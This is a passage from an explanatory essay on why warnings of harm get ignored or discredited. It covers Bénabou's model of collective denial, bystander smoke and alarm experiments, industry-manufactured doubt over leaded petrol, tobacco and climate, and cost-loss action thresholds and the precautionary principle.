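2. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it (realism) or ignores it, forgets it or explains it away (denial). The choice need not be conscious.
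3. Realists stop work on the project, while people in denial carry on.
4. While they wait for the outcome, people feel hope or dread, depending on the result they expect.
5. The result arrives.

Denying a warning makes the wait for the outcome more pleasant but leads to worse decisions. Denial is more comforting relative to facing the truth when the truth is worse, and how bad the truth is depends partly on what other people do.

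Suppose the bad news is that θ = −10, and α = 0.5. A realist stops, so *e* = 0. If the others stop too, the realist's result is −10 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) = 0, so the bad news causes no extra loss. If the others carry on, the result is −10 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = −5. The realist then loses 5 despite doing the right thing, and knows in advance that the loss is coming.

To see how this affects the choice, suppose also that effort lowers a person's utility by 2 and that good news would have meant θ = +10. People feel hope or dread worth 0.6 times the result they expect. People in denial fool themselves completely, so they expect a result of 10 and enjoy hope worth 6.

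| | The others stop | The others carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the news and stop** | 0 | −8 (a result of −5 and dread of −3) |
| **Deny the news and carry on** | −1 (a result of −5, effort of −2, hope of +6) | −6 (a result of −10, effort of −2, hope of +6) |

Carrying on makes a person materially worse off by 7, whether the others stop or carry on. If the others stop, denial improves the person's feelings by 6, slightly less than the material loss. If the others carry on, denial replaces dread of 3 with hope of 6, an improvement of 9, which exceeds the loss. A group of realists will therefore stay realistic, and a group in denial will stay in denial, although everyone in it ends up with −6 instead of 0. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It doesn't depend on people copying the others or assuming that they know more.

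The effect reverses if other people's optimism is useful. When a sports team hears that its chances are poor, each player is still better off if the others keep trying. Their effort makes the bad news less painful, so each player has less reason to deny it.

Denial also spreads less easily if people can protect themselves from their colleagues' mistakes. With α = 0.9, a realist whose colleagues carry on loses 1, plus 0.6 in dread, while someone in denial still ends up with −6. The model therefore predicts more denial among people whose pensions, skills or reputations tie them to the group. One of Bénabou's examples is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any point.

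Beliefs pass down from leaders because a leader's mistakes usually hurt subordinates far more than subordinates' mistakes hurt the leader. Suppose a manager who ignores bad news lowers a worker's payoff by 5, while a worker who ignores it lowers the manager's by only 0.1. The worker faces much the same choice as in the table, and will find the news harder to accept if the manager is in denial. The manager's choice hardly depends on the worker. The worker therefore tends to adopt the manager's realism or denial. Workers may also defer to managers because they fear them or think them better informed, but the model produces the same pattern without assuming either.

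Bénabou's work also suggests why groups that ignore warnings treat dissenters badly. Once people have committed themselves, a colleague who repeats the bad news may only spoil their hopes, so they will refuse to listen. Bénabou therefore argues that an organisation should protect dissent before there is any bad news its members would rather not hear.

The model shows that denial can spread in this way, but it doesn't show that it usually does. Whether denial spreads depends on how much people care about hope and dread. If those feelings counted for 0.2 of the expected result instead of 0.6, accepting the news would be better whatever the others did. Bénabou also treats the news as a reliable guide to the project's value. A real warning may be wrong, in which case the optimists may simply have judged it correctly.

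### Evidence that stakes affect beliefs

Bénabou cites, among other evidence, an experiment by Eil and Rao (2011), who gave people several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked on intelligence and physical attractiveness. Participants estimated their own ranks under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. They changed their estimates by roughly the amount Bayes' rule requires after good news, but by too little after bad news. Möbius and colleagues (2010) ran a similar experiment on intelligence and found that people reacted too weakly to both kinds of news, especially bad news. In both studies, a significant share of people paid to avoid learning their exact score. Neither the bias nor the avoidance appeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random.

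Underreacting to each piece of bad news can add up to a large error. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1:4 that a product is dangerous, then sees three independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds should rise to 27:4, a probability of 87%. If he treats each ratio as 1.5, they rise only to about 3.4:4, or 46%. Because he raised his estimate after every study, he can honestly say that he follows the evidence.

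The experiments on intelligence and looks concern self-image, and money may affect beliefs differently. Mayraz (2011) tested financial interest by assigning people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paying them to predict it accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they would gain from a high price or a low one.

The American housing bubble of the 2000s provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues (2012) compared the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation (the business of turning home loans into tradable investments) with those of real estate lawyers and of financial analysts who covered companies outside housing. The mortgage managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak and slower to sell when prices began to fall. This suggests that they believed in the market, contrary to the common view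 that bankers knew it was unsound and carried on because of their bonuses. In his *Groupthink* slides, Bénabou adds that the managers did significantly worse as a result, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that distorted beliefs were "a potentially important contributing factor to the crisis."

The study is good evidence that many insiders believed in the housing market. It is weaker evidence that their jobs caused the belief. People who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages, and those with larger bonuses may have had more to spend on houses. The study also covers mid-level managers, whose superiors may have known better.

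Foote and colleagues (2012) found that analysts at the banks that issued mortgage-backed securities had worked out fairly well what would happen to the securities if house prices fell, but gave a fall a very low probability, even after prices had started to drop across the country. The banks kept many of the securities and suffered huge losses. The analysts already understood the mechanism, so explaining it further would not have helped them.

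### When nobody else looks worried

People also fail to act on warnings they gain nothing by ignoring, because those around them seem calm. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people wait in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of those who waited alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who waited with two of the researchers' assistants, who ignored it.

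According to a psychology textbook hosted by CNM, a college in New Mexico, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three. The 38% often given as the share of people who reported it is therefore the share of groups. This makes the result more striking, because if each person had been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, at least one of the three would have done so in 98% of groups.

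The usual explanation is that people who are unsure whether they are in danger look at one another to find out. Each tries to appear calm while doing so, and the others take that calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A later experiment at Brown University, *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested the idea with a fire alarm. Its 150 participants thought they were taking part in a study of visual attention. Ten minutes into a picture-matching task, the alarm went off. Some participants were alone, some were next to an assistant who glanced at the alarm and carried on with the task, and some were next to an assistant who left. Half of the participants did all this in a virtual copy of the room, with a computer-generated companion. The table compares the two experiments. (The percentages for each room at Brown follow from the odds ratios and totals that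 the researchers report.)

| | Alone | With people who ignored the danger | With someone who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, 1968: reported it | 75% | 10% | Not tested |
| Fire alarm, real room: left | 68% | 12% | 92% |
| Fire alarm, virtual room: left | 36% | 24% | 60% |

A passive companion had a similarly large effect in the real room of the Brown experiment, which was not an exact repeat of the original. The experiment also showed that one person who acts can have the opposite effect. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

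We can't infer from these results how experts or officials respond to warnings. The participants had minutes to decide, knew little about the danger and mostly sat with strangers. They may also have assumed that the university would not let them come to harm. A regulator has months to read the evidence, can consult colleagues, and may have a career or a budget at stake. Regulators plausibly also take their colleagues' calm as a sign of safety, but neither experiment tested that.

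Even in public emergencies, the effect is not universal. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular beliefs, cites a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually step in when a real conflict breaks out and that help was more likely when more people were present. One possible reason is that a fight is easier to recognise than a faint smell of smoke.

### Would they accept the evidence if it paid?

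A decision-maker can check whether a gain is shaping people's judgement by asking whether they would accept equally strong evidence if doing so were profitable. Suppose a company rejects a study of 400 workers that found more illness among those who handled its product, saying 400 is too few. If it has advertised the product's benefits based on a study of 100, sample size is probably not its real objection.

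The asbestos industry seems to have accepted weak evidence more readily when it was reassuring. In 1899 a 33-year-old patient told Murray that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Nobody checked his story. In 1952 the company doctor at Turner Brothers visited asbestos mines in Canada and reported being assured that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous. Both reports were hearsay about a few workers, but the reassuring one went to the company's management as useful information.

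Another useful check is to look for people who have seen similar evidence but would gain by believing it. In 1917 Britain's Factory Department found too little evidence against asbestos to justify further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada, who would have had to pay for the illness, were refusing to cover asbestos workers. That does not prove the department was biased, because an insurer loses little by turning away a few customers and can therefore act on weaker evidence than a government considering rules for a whole industry.

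Two people can agree that there is a 10% chance of harm and still disagree about whether to close a factory, so the question to ask both sides is how likely the danger is, not whether they would act on it. If they read the same study and one says 10% while the other says 60%, their interests may be affecting what they believe, although they may also have had different estimates before reading it.

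The test works best before anyone knows the result. The decision-maker can show a study's plan to the company, its critics and the person who gave the warning, and ask each to write down how much a result in either direction would change their estimate of the risk. People who accept the method at that stage will find it harder to dismiss later. The person who gave the warning should have to answer too, because a reassuring result would threaten their reputation for foresight.

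## How companies and agencies discredit or bury warnings

People who profit from a product sometimes try to weaken a warning about it, for example by controlling the research or attacking the person who gave the warning. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look weaker than it is. The makers of leaded petrol kept up such an effort for about fifty years. Many letters from the 1920s survive, so historians can compare what people said in public and in private.

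### Leaded petrol goes on sale

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 as Ethyl, and the makers kept the word "lead" out of their advertising. Midgley knew of an alternative, petrol mixed with 30% alcohol. He had driven to an engineers' meeting on it in 1921 and praised it there, though it was expensive. By 1925, according to the European Environment Agency, he and his superior Charles Kettering were denying that any alternative existed.

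Scientists warned about leaded gasoline before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. One official there wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the risk, Thomas Midgley of General Motors admitted that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985).

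Workers who made the additive soon began to die, at least two at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and four at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers called the Deepwater plant the House of the Butterflies because so many of them hallucinated insects. In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Midgley blamed carelessness. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and said he was taking no risk, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

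The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released a study, funded by General Motors, that found no danger to the public. The first contract, in 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts, and later that summer the newly formed Ethyl Corporation gained the right to approve them. The bureau had agreed to keep quiet while the work went on, but in July a General Motors research director told the American Medical Association that the results would be reassuring.

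Scientists at Harvard criticised the study as inadequate. Emery Hayhurst, a respected official at the Ohio Department of Health, defended the fuel in an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Few people knew that he was also a consultant for Ethyl.

### The 1925 conference and Kehoe's rule

The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, thought a factory might be able to control the hazard, but asked "how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson wanted the companies to prove the fuel harmless before they sold it. Frank Howard of Ethyl called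 the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

Most public health professionals disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton. They thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof of harm, and the evidence at the time was ambiguous. But some were less confident than they sounded, so the majority seemed surer in public than it was. Hayhurst said publicly that any poisonings should have shown up during 27 months of sales. In private he agreed with a colleague who thought that lead did not belong in the human body, but added, "I am afraid human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

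Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom General Motors had hired to study the sick workers, proposed the rule that settled whether leaded petrol could be sold. He said its distribution would be "discontinued from that moment" if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard, but that nobody should discard something so useful on the basis of opinion. This rule favoured the companies whatever the truth was, although it sounds like ordinary respect for evidence. Nriagu (1998) explains why in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, drawing on work by Alan Loeb. The companies were right to sell the fuel if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, they could keep selling it during the long time it would take to prove this, while the public bore the risk. Kehoe's promise also set no standard of proof, and nobody could enforce it.

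Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 workers, including 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, and found "no good grounds" at present for a ban. The study could easily have missed a serious danger. If leaded petrol had made one in 200 such workers seriously ill by then, the committee would still have had a 51% chance of finding no case among the 134. It tested no children, so it could not have found harm to them.

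The committee warned that longer use of leaded gasoline might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. The Public Health Service never did that research and left it to the industry, as Kehoe advised. Sales resumed in 1926, and the committee's provisional approval became permanent because no one independent followed up.

### What Clair Patterson measured

For the next forty years, the industry paid for nearly all American research on leaded petrol, and Kehoe directed most of it. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors helped set up his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He was also Ethyl's medical director.

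Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and concluded that some lead was normal and harmless. Critics replied that those workers had breathed the same factory air. He then tested people in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead, so Kehoe still had no unexposed group for comparison.

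Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, began studying lead pollution by accident. He had worked out the age of the Earth from tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, and even from people's hair, kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. Using the methods he developed there, he found far more lead near the surface of the ocean than deeper down, and calculated that petrol could account for the difference. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried as much as 100 times more lead in their bodies than their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech. Measurements of old polar ice later confirmed that lead in the air had risen enormously.

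Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology. His criticism was partly fair, because Patterson had shown that people carried a great deal of lead but not that it made them ill. Much of the evidence of harm at ordinary levels came later, including a 1979 study in which Herbert Needleman and his colleagues compared children's intelligence with the lead in their milk teeth. But Patterson had shown that normal lead levels were not natural, which removed the main reason for thinking they were safe.

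Needleman reports that representatives of Ethyl offered Patterson research money for favourable results. Patterson turned them down and then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to have him fired. In a 1995 interview, Patterson said that oil companies had also tried to get the Atomic Energy Commission to stop funding him. Much of this rests on his own word, and Needleman was on the same side of the dispute. There is better evidence that the National Research Council kept him off its panel on airborne lead, set up in 1970. The council left out four experienced researchers who were worried about lead, including him, though one later became a consultant. It also made Kehoe a consultant and had a DuPont scientist write two important sections.

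### The phase-out and the harm

The US began removing lead from petrol partly because it ruined catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency also proposed limits on health grounds in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that the official in charge had trouble finding scientists willing to support the limits publicly. Ethyl and DuPont sued, but an appeal court upheld the rules in 1976. Over the next four years, lead use in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021.

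The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. These figures are model estimates rather than counts. UNEP led the campaign against the fuel, and Africanews (2021) reports that the dollar figure dates from 2010. In 1985, the EPA made a much narrower estimate, cited in Type Investigations (2000), that lead-related heart disease had killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

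The damage to children is better documented. In a pooled analysis of seven studies, children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about six IQ points lower than those with less than 1. In the late 1970s, 78% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms per decilitre. So the harm was enormous even if UNEP's figure for deaths is several times too high.

### The same methods in tobacco and fossil fuels

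A company that funds nearly all the research on its product can choose which questions to ask, so it doesn't have to falsify anything. Cigarette makers had less control because independent scientists were already linking smoking to lung cancer. But in 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which spent much of its money on basic research that could not show whether cigarettes caused the disease. They could then cite this work as a reason to wait.

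Companies can also demand proof that nobody could supply. *Science for precautionary decision-making* (Grandjean, 2013) describes how industry groups promoted guidelines for "Good Epidemiological Practice" to disqualify unwelcome studies, including those on second-hand smoke. Sceptics often added that only a doubling of risk was believable. Non-smokers who live with a smoker have roughly a 20% to 30% higher risk of lung cancer, so no accurate study of them, however large, could have met that standard.

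Midgley had treated a lack of data on lead in the streets as a reason for confidence, and tobacco companies did much the same in January 1954. In *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement that ran in newspapers across the United States, they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They also said they believed their products were not harmful to health. The first claim was arguable if proof meant certainty, but the second did not follow from it.

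In 1996, the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of improperly removing expressions of doubt from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change chapter on human influence on the climate. Santer, the chapter's lead author, had revised it in response to reviewers, as the panel's rules required, and the panel's leaders defended him. But he still had to spend months answering charges about his conduct.

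Some companies also keep their own findings from the public. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The oil company Exxon is a less clear-cut case. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in *Science* in 2023 that 63% to 83% of the global warming projections Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 proved accurate. During part of that time, the company ran advertisements stressing that the science was unsettled. But its scientists published some of this work in journals, so the advertisements contradicted the company's research more than they concealed it.

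A reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety if the company could have withheld other results. Suppose a test gives a reassuring result 20% of the time if a product is dangerous and 90% of the time if it is safe. If the company runs one test and must publish it, a reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 and lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 18%. But if the company runs five independent tests and publishes only one reassuring result, it will have one to publish 67% of the time if the product is dangerous and almost always if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, and the probability of danger falls only to 40%. Decision-makers should therefore ask for a list of every test the company began.

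### Filters inside agencies

Warnings can also get lost when nobody is trying to suppress them. Grandjean and his colleagues counted how often 78 environmental journals covered particular chemicals between 2000 and 2009. Lead had 8,926 links to articles, while triclosan, a germ-killer in cosmetics that had begun to cause concern, had 259. They also counted links for thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA considered a priority for research because so little was known about them. These had 352 links in total, and five of them had none.

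Research can stay concentrated on familiar hazards such as lead and mercury without anyone planning it. Laboratories already own the instruments for measuring lead, and researchers who need to publish often can do so faster on a subject they know. Funders can easily find reviewers for such projects and expect few surprises. Grandjean, who has written many papers on both metals, admits that he is part of the problem. He also notes that some of this research has produced breakthroughs, and that opponents of regulation often used uncertainty about these metals to call for more studies. Manufactured doubt about old hazards can therefore take money from research on new ones.

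Warnings and caveats can also be lost when findings are summarised and repeated. In 1926 the committee on leaded petrol omitted one member's recommendation to keep looking for alternatives. From a study of 252 workers, it concluded only that there were no good grounds for a ban at present, but Nriagu notes that this was widely reported as a clean bill of health. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe".

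The warning about cold O-rings weakened similarly as it moved up through NASA. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a failure at 40%, and three managers in turn cut the figure by a quarter before passing it on. The person at the top hears 17%, though each manager made only a modest adjustment. Some softening is deliberate, however. Philip Cooney, a White House official and former lobbyist for the American Petroleum Institute, edited government climate reports in 2002 and 2003 to emphasise uncertainty. The simplest precaution is to read the original assessment as well as the summary, and to speak to the person who made the assessment.

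### When the people spreading doubt are the minority

Being in the minority doesn't show that an expert is honest or that the majority is compromised. The tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns also presented their scientists as a brave minority, and some of them were distinguished. Clarence Cook Little, who led the tobacco committee's scientific work, was a geneticist and former head of a national cancer society. Frederick Seitz, who joined the attack on Santer, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences and had also advised a tobacco company.

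The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to say when such dissent damages science, in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015). Dissent can force researchers to spend their time answering bad objections, and can make them afraid to study a subject or state their conclusions plainly. Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent from a hypothesis, such as "this product causes cancer", is harmful to inquiry if four conditions all hold:

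- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates the established standards of the field.
- It guards against costs to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those costs and risks fall largely on different people.

Research designed to make second-hand smoke look harmless could meet all four criteria. Patterson was trying to protect the public, so his work would not meet them, and his opponents could not have used them against him.

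Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to this approach in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They argue that nobody can apply such criteria reliably, because people disagree about which consequences are severe and whether someone has broken a standard. Sometimes the dissenter is challenging the standard itself. Labelling dissent as harmful could therefore silence people who are right, or discourage them from speaking. They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy and argue openly about the values behind a policy.

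It can be hard to separate serious scientific objections from industry efforts to discredit a warning. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. He was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, and he was wrong, but his objection was serious and answering it improved the science. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that a hidden trait could explain a ninefold risk of lung cancer in smokers only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody knew of any such trait.

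The criteria also have a gap. The third condition concerns only people who favour producers, so it does not cover a careless or dishonest warning. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. He had not disclosed that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers were paying him. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. (Biddle and Leuschner offered their conditions as enough to make dissent harmful, not as the only way it can be.)

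De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection applies most strongly to attempts to silence dissenters. A decision-maker only has to decide how much weight each person's claims deserve, which she can do without silencing anyone. She can ask the same questions of people who warn and people who reassure.

| Question | Patterson, who warned | Wakefield, who warned | Kehoe, who reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
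| Who paid, and did the findings suit them? | Partly the oil industry, whose interests his findings hurt | Lawyers whose case his findings helped | The makers of leaded petrol, whose product he defended |
| Did the claim pass a test that it could have failed? | Yes: old polar ice held far less lead than recent ice | No: large studies found no more autism in vaccinated children | No: he never found an unexposed group to compare |
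| Could others repeat the work? | Yes, after they learned his methods | They tried and did not find the link | Few had the money to try |
| How did they respond to a serious objection? | He went on to collect new kinds of evidence | He stood by the claim after ten of his co-authors withdrew it | He replaced one contaminated comparison group with another |

The questions are easier to answer in hindsight, and no single answer is decisive. In 1965 almost nobody else could measure lead as accurately as Patterson, so he would have done badly on the third question at first. Fisher would do badly on the first question but well on the second, because he proposed something others could test. His proposal failed, which strengthened the case against cigarettes.

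The scientists who found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer also have ties that critics object to, but they do better than Kehoe on the second and third questions.

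## How likely harm must be before action is justified

A warning may be worth acting on even if it has only a 16% chance of being right. That depends on how bad the harm would be, how much a protective measure costs and how well it works.

Call the probability of harm *p*, the loss *L*, the cost of the measure *C* and the fraction of the loss it prevents *e*. Without the measure, the expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* for certain and still face an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The measure is worth taking when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

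**p > C / (eL)**

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a measure prevents the whole loss, the threshold is *C*/*L*. Weather researchers call this simpler version the cost-loss model, and *GenCast* (2023), a weather forecasting paper, cites work on it from 1952 and 1977. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a rule for measures that only reduce the loss, and that rule leads to the formula above.

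### Finishing the flame retardant example

After her peers dismissed her warning that a flame retardant would poison a region's groundwater, the chemist had a 16% chance of being right. Suppose the poisoning would cost £100 million, and the water company could prevent half the damage by fitting filters for £1 million. Filters are worth fitting if the chance of poisoning is above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%, so the company should fit them. They would cut its expected loss from £16 million to £8 million, a saving of £7 million after paying for the filters.

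If her peers had carefully checked her measurements and rejected them, the probability would have been about 5%, and the filters would still have been worth fitting. But other changes would reverse the decision:

| What changes | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Loss | Threshold | Act at 16%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1 million | 50% | £100 million | 2% | Yes |
| Filters cost more | £10 million | 50% | £100 million | 20% | No |
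| Filters hardly work | £1 million | 5% | £100 million | 20% | No |
| The damage is smaller | £1 million | 50% | £10 million | 20% | No |
| A ban replaces the filters | £20 million | 95% | £100 million | 21% | No |

The ban would cost twenty times as much as the original filters but prevent only nearly twice as much damage, so harm must be about ten times as likely to justify it. The water company can therefore fit filters while the government declines to ban the chemical, even if both put the probability of harm at 16%.

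A ban is harder to justify once the filters are in place. They have already halved the possible loss, so a ban might prevent only another £45 million, and the probability of harm needed to justify it would rise to 20/45, or 44%. Anyone who proposes several measures should work out what each adds to the others.

Often nobody knows the loss to within a factor of ten. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) suggests working out the range of costs for which a policy would still be worthwhile. If the chance of harm is 16%, filters that prevent half the damage are worth fitting if they cost less than 8% of the loss. People who disagree about whether the loss would be £50 million or £500 million can still agree that £1 million filters are worth fitting, because 8% of the lower figure is £4 million.

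### Acting on warnings that are probably false

Suppose the water company receives a hundred unrelated warnings like the chemist's and spends £1 million on each. If 16 are true, it spends £100 million to prevent £800 million of damage. Of that £100 million, £84 million goes towards dangers that did not exist, so a critic could truthfully say that most of the precautions were unnecessary.

Volcano warnings involve the same trade-off. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting model on old seismic records to see what would have happened if people had acted on its forecasts. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model would have given 40 false alarms. The researchers estimate that closing the trails at every alarm would still have cut losses by about 90%. They based that estimate on a single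 eruption and assumed that people would have obeyed every closure.

The comparison can give quite a different result over a short period. No eruption killed anyone during the period studied at Ruapehu in New Zealand, and the modelled cost of precautions eventually exceeded the cost of doing nothing. The researchers attribute this to a lucky run without a serious eruption.

The formula also works only with real probabilities. In one analysis of Whakaari, another New Zealand volcano, the researchers assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions costs $20 million, so a missed eruption costs $4 million on average. That gives a threshold of 12.5%, but the best cut-off for the model's output was about 0.89, probably because the output is far higher than the true chance of an eruption. Before using any forecaster's figures, a decision-maker should check that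 events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

### Waiting for better evidence

Suppose a year-long study costing £0.5 million would show for certain whether the flame retardant is dangerous. The table gives the average gain, compared with doing nothing, from acting now and from acting only if the study confirms the danger.

| | Act now | Wait, with no damage in the meantime | Wait, when delay halves what the measure can prevent |
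|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | £7.0 million | £7.3 million | £3.3 million |
| Ban | −£4.8 million | £11.5 million | £3.9 million |

If waiting does no damage, the study is well worth its price, because the government would then pay for a ban only if the danger was real. But if the chemical is already seeping into rock from which nobody can remove it, the company should fit the filters now. If the delay would do less damage than in the last column, it can be worth fitting the filters now and studying the chemical before deciding on a ban.

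Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. The company can remove the filters later, but a factory that closes may never reopen, so waiting is more useful before closing a factory than before installing filters.

A study helps with a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. The careful check by the chemist's peers could have lowered the probability that her warning was true to 5%, which is still above the filters' threshold of 2%, so there was no reason to delay the filters until the check was done. But the check could have changed the decision about a ban. By the figures used earlier, her peers would confirm a true warning 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, so their confirmation would have raised the probability from 18% to 64%, enough to justify a ban even with the filters in place.

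### Inductive risk

How much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. He thought we should demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

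Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. This suits the action threshold, which keeps the probability of harm separate from the consequences of acting or not acting. But Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability requires judging that the evidence for it is good enough.

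Heather Douglas later showed that such judgements come up throughout a study. In research on dioxin, for example, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) quotes Douglas's comparison of hospitals and courts. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms so that they miss very few heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones. Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it, and that people who dismiss a warning of catastrophe therefore carry a heavier burden of proof.

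He is right about when to act, but a large potential loss doesn't make a warning more likely to be true. Experts and officials can also count the stakes twice. Suppose a pathologist classifies every doubtful slide as a tumour because missing a carcinogen would be so serious. If an official then applies a very low threshold for the same reason, the decision will be more cautious than either intended. The pathologist could avoid this by reporting the results both with and without the doubtful slides.

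### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with the same problem through the precautionary principle. In its weak form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle holds only that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible harm should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Almost anyone who accepts the action threshold can agree with that, since a 16% chance is far from certainty. But the declaration does not specify how much evidence is enough.

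The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol was almost the reverse, since it allowed sales to continue until someone proved harm.

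The EU's treaty bases environmental policy on the principle without defining it. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames confusion over definitions, some of which contain triple negatives, for part of the resistance to it. The chapter also argues that timely policy needs less evidence than scientists require to establish a cause. It describes three cases in which regulators acted fairly quickly after only four to seven people had developed very rare cancers or low sperm counts. (A few cases can be strong evidence if the condition hardly ever occurs otherwise.)

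The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions also carry risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid the precaution as well as the activity. If a government bans nuclear power, the country may burn more coal, and if it demands more testing of a new drug, patients may die waiting. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He still supports a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

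In the formula, *C* has to include any harm the measure itself causes. If banning the flame retardant would lead to more house fires, the harm to people in those fires counts toward *C*.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), that the principle is workable if people apply it consistently. Each version of it has to specify a kind of harm, how much evidence of that harm is enough, and a measure to take. Steel also requires that a version not forbid the measure it recommends, and that people choose, among the measures that pass this test, the one with the least cost and fewest side effects.

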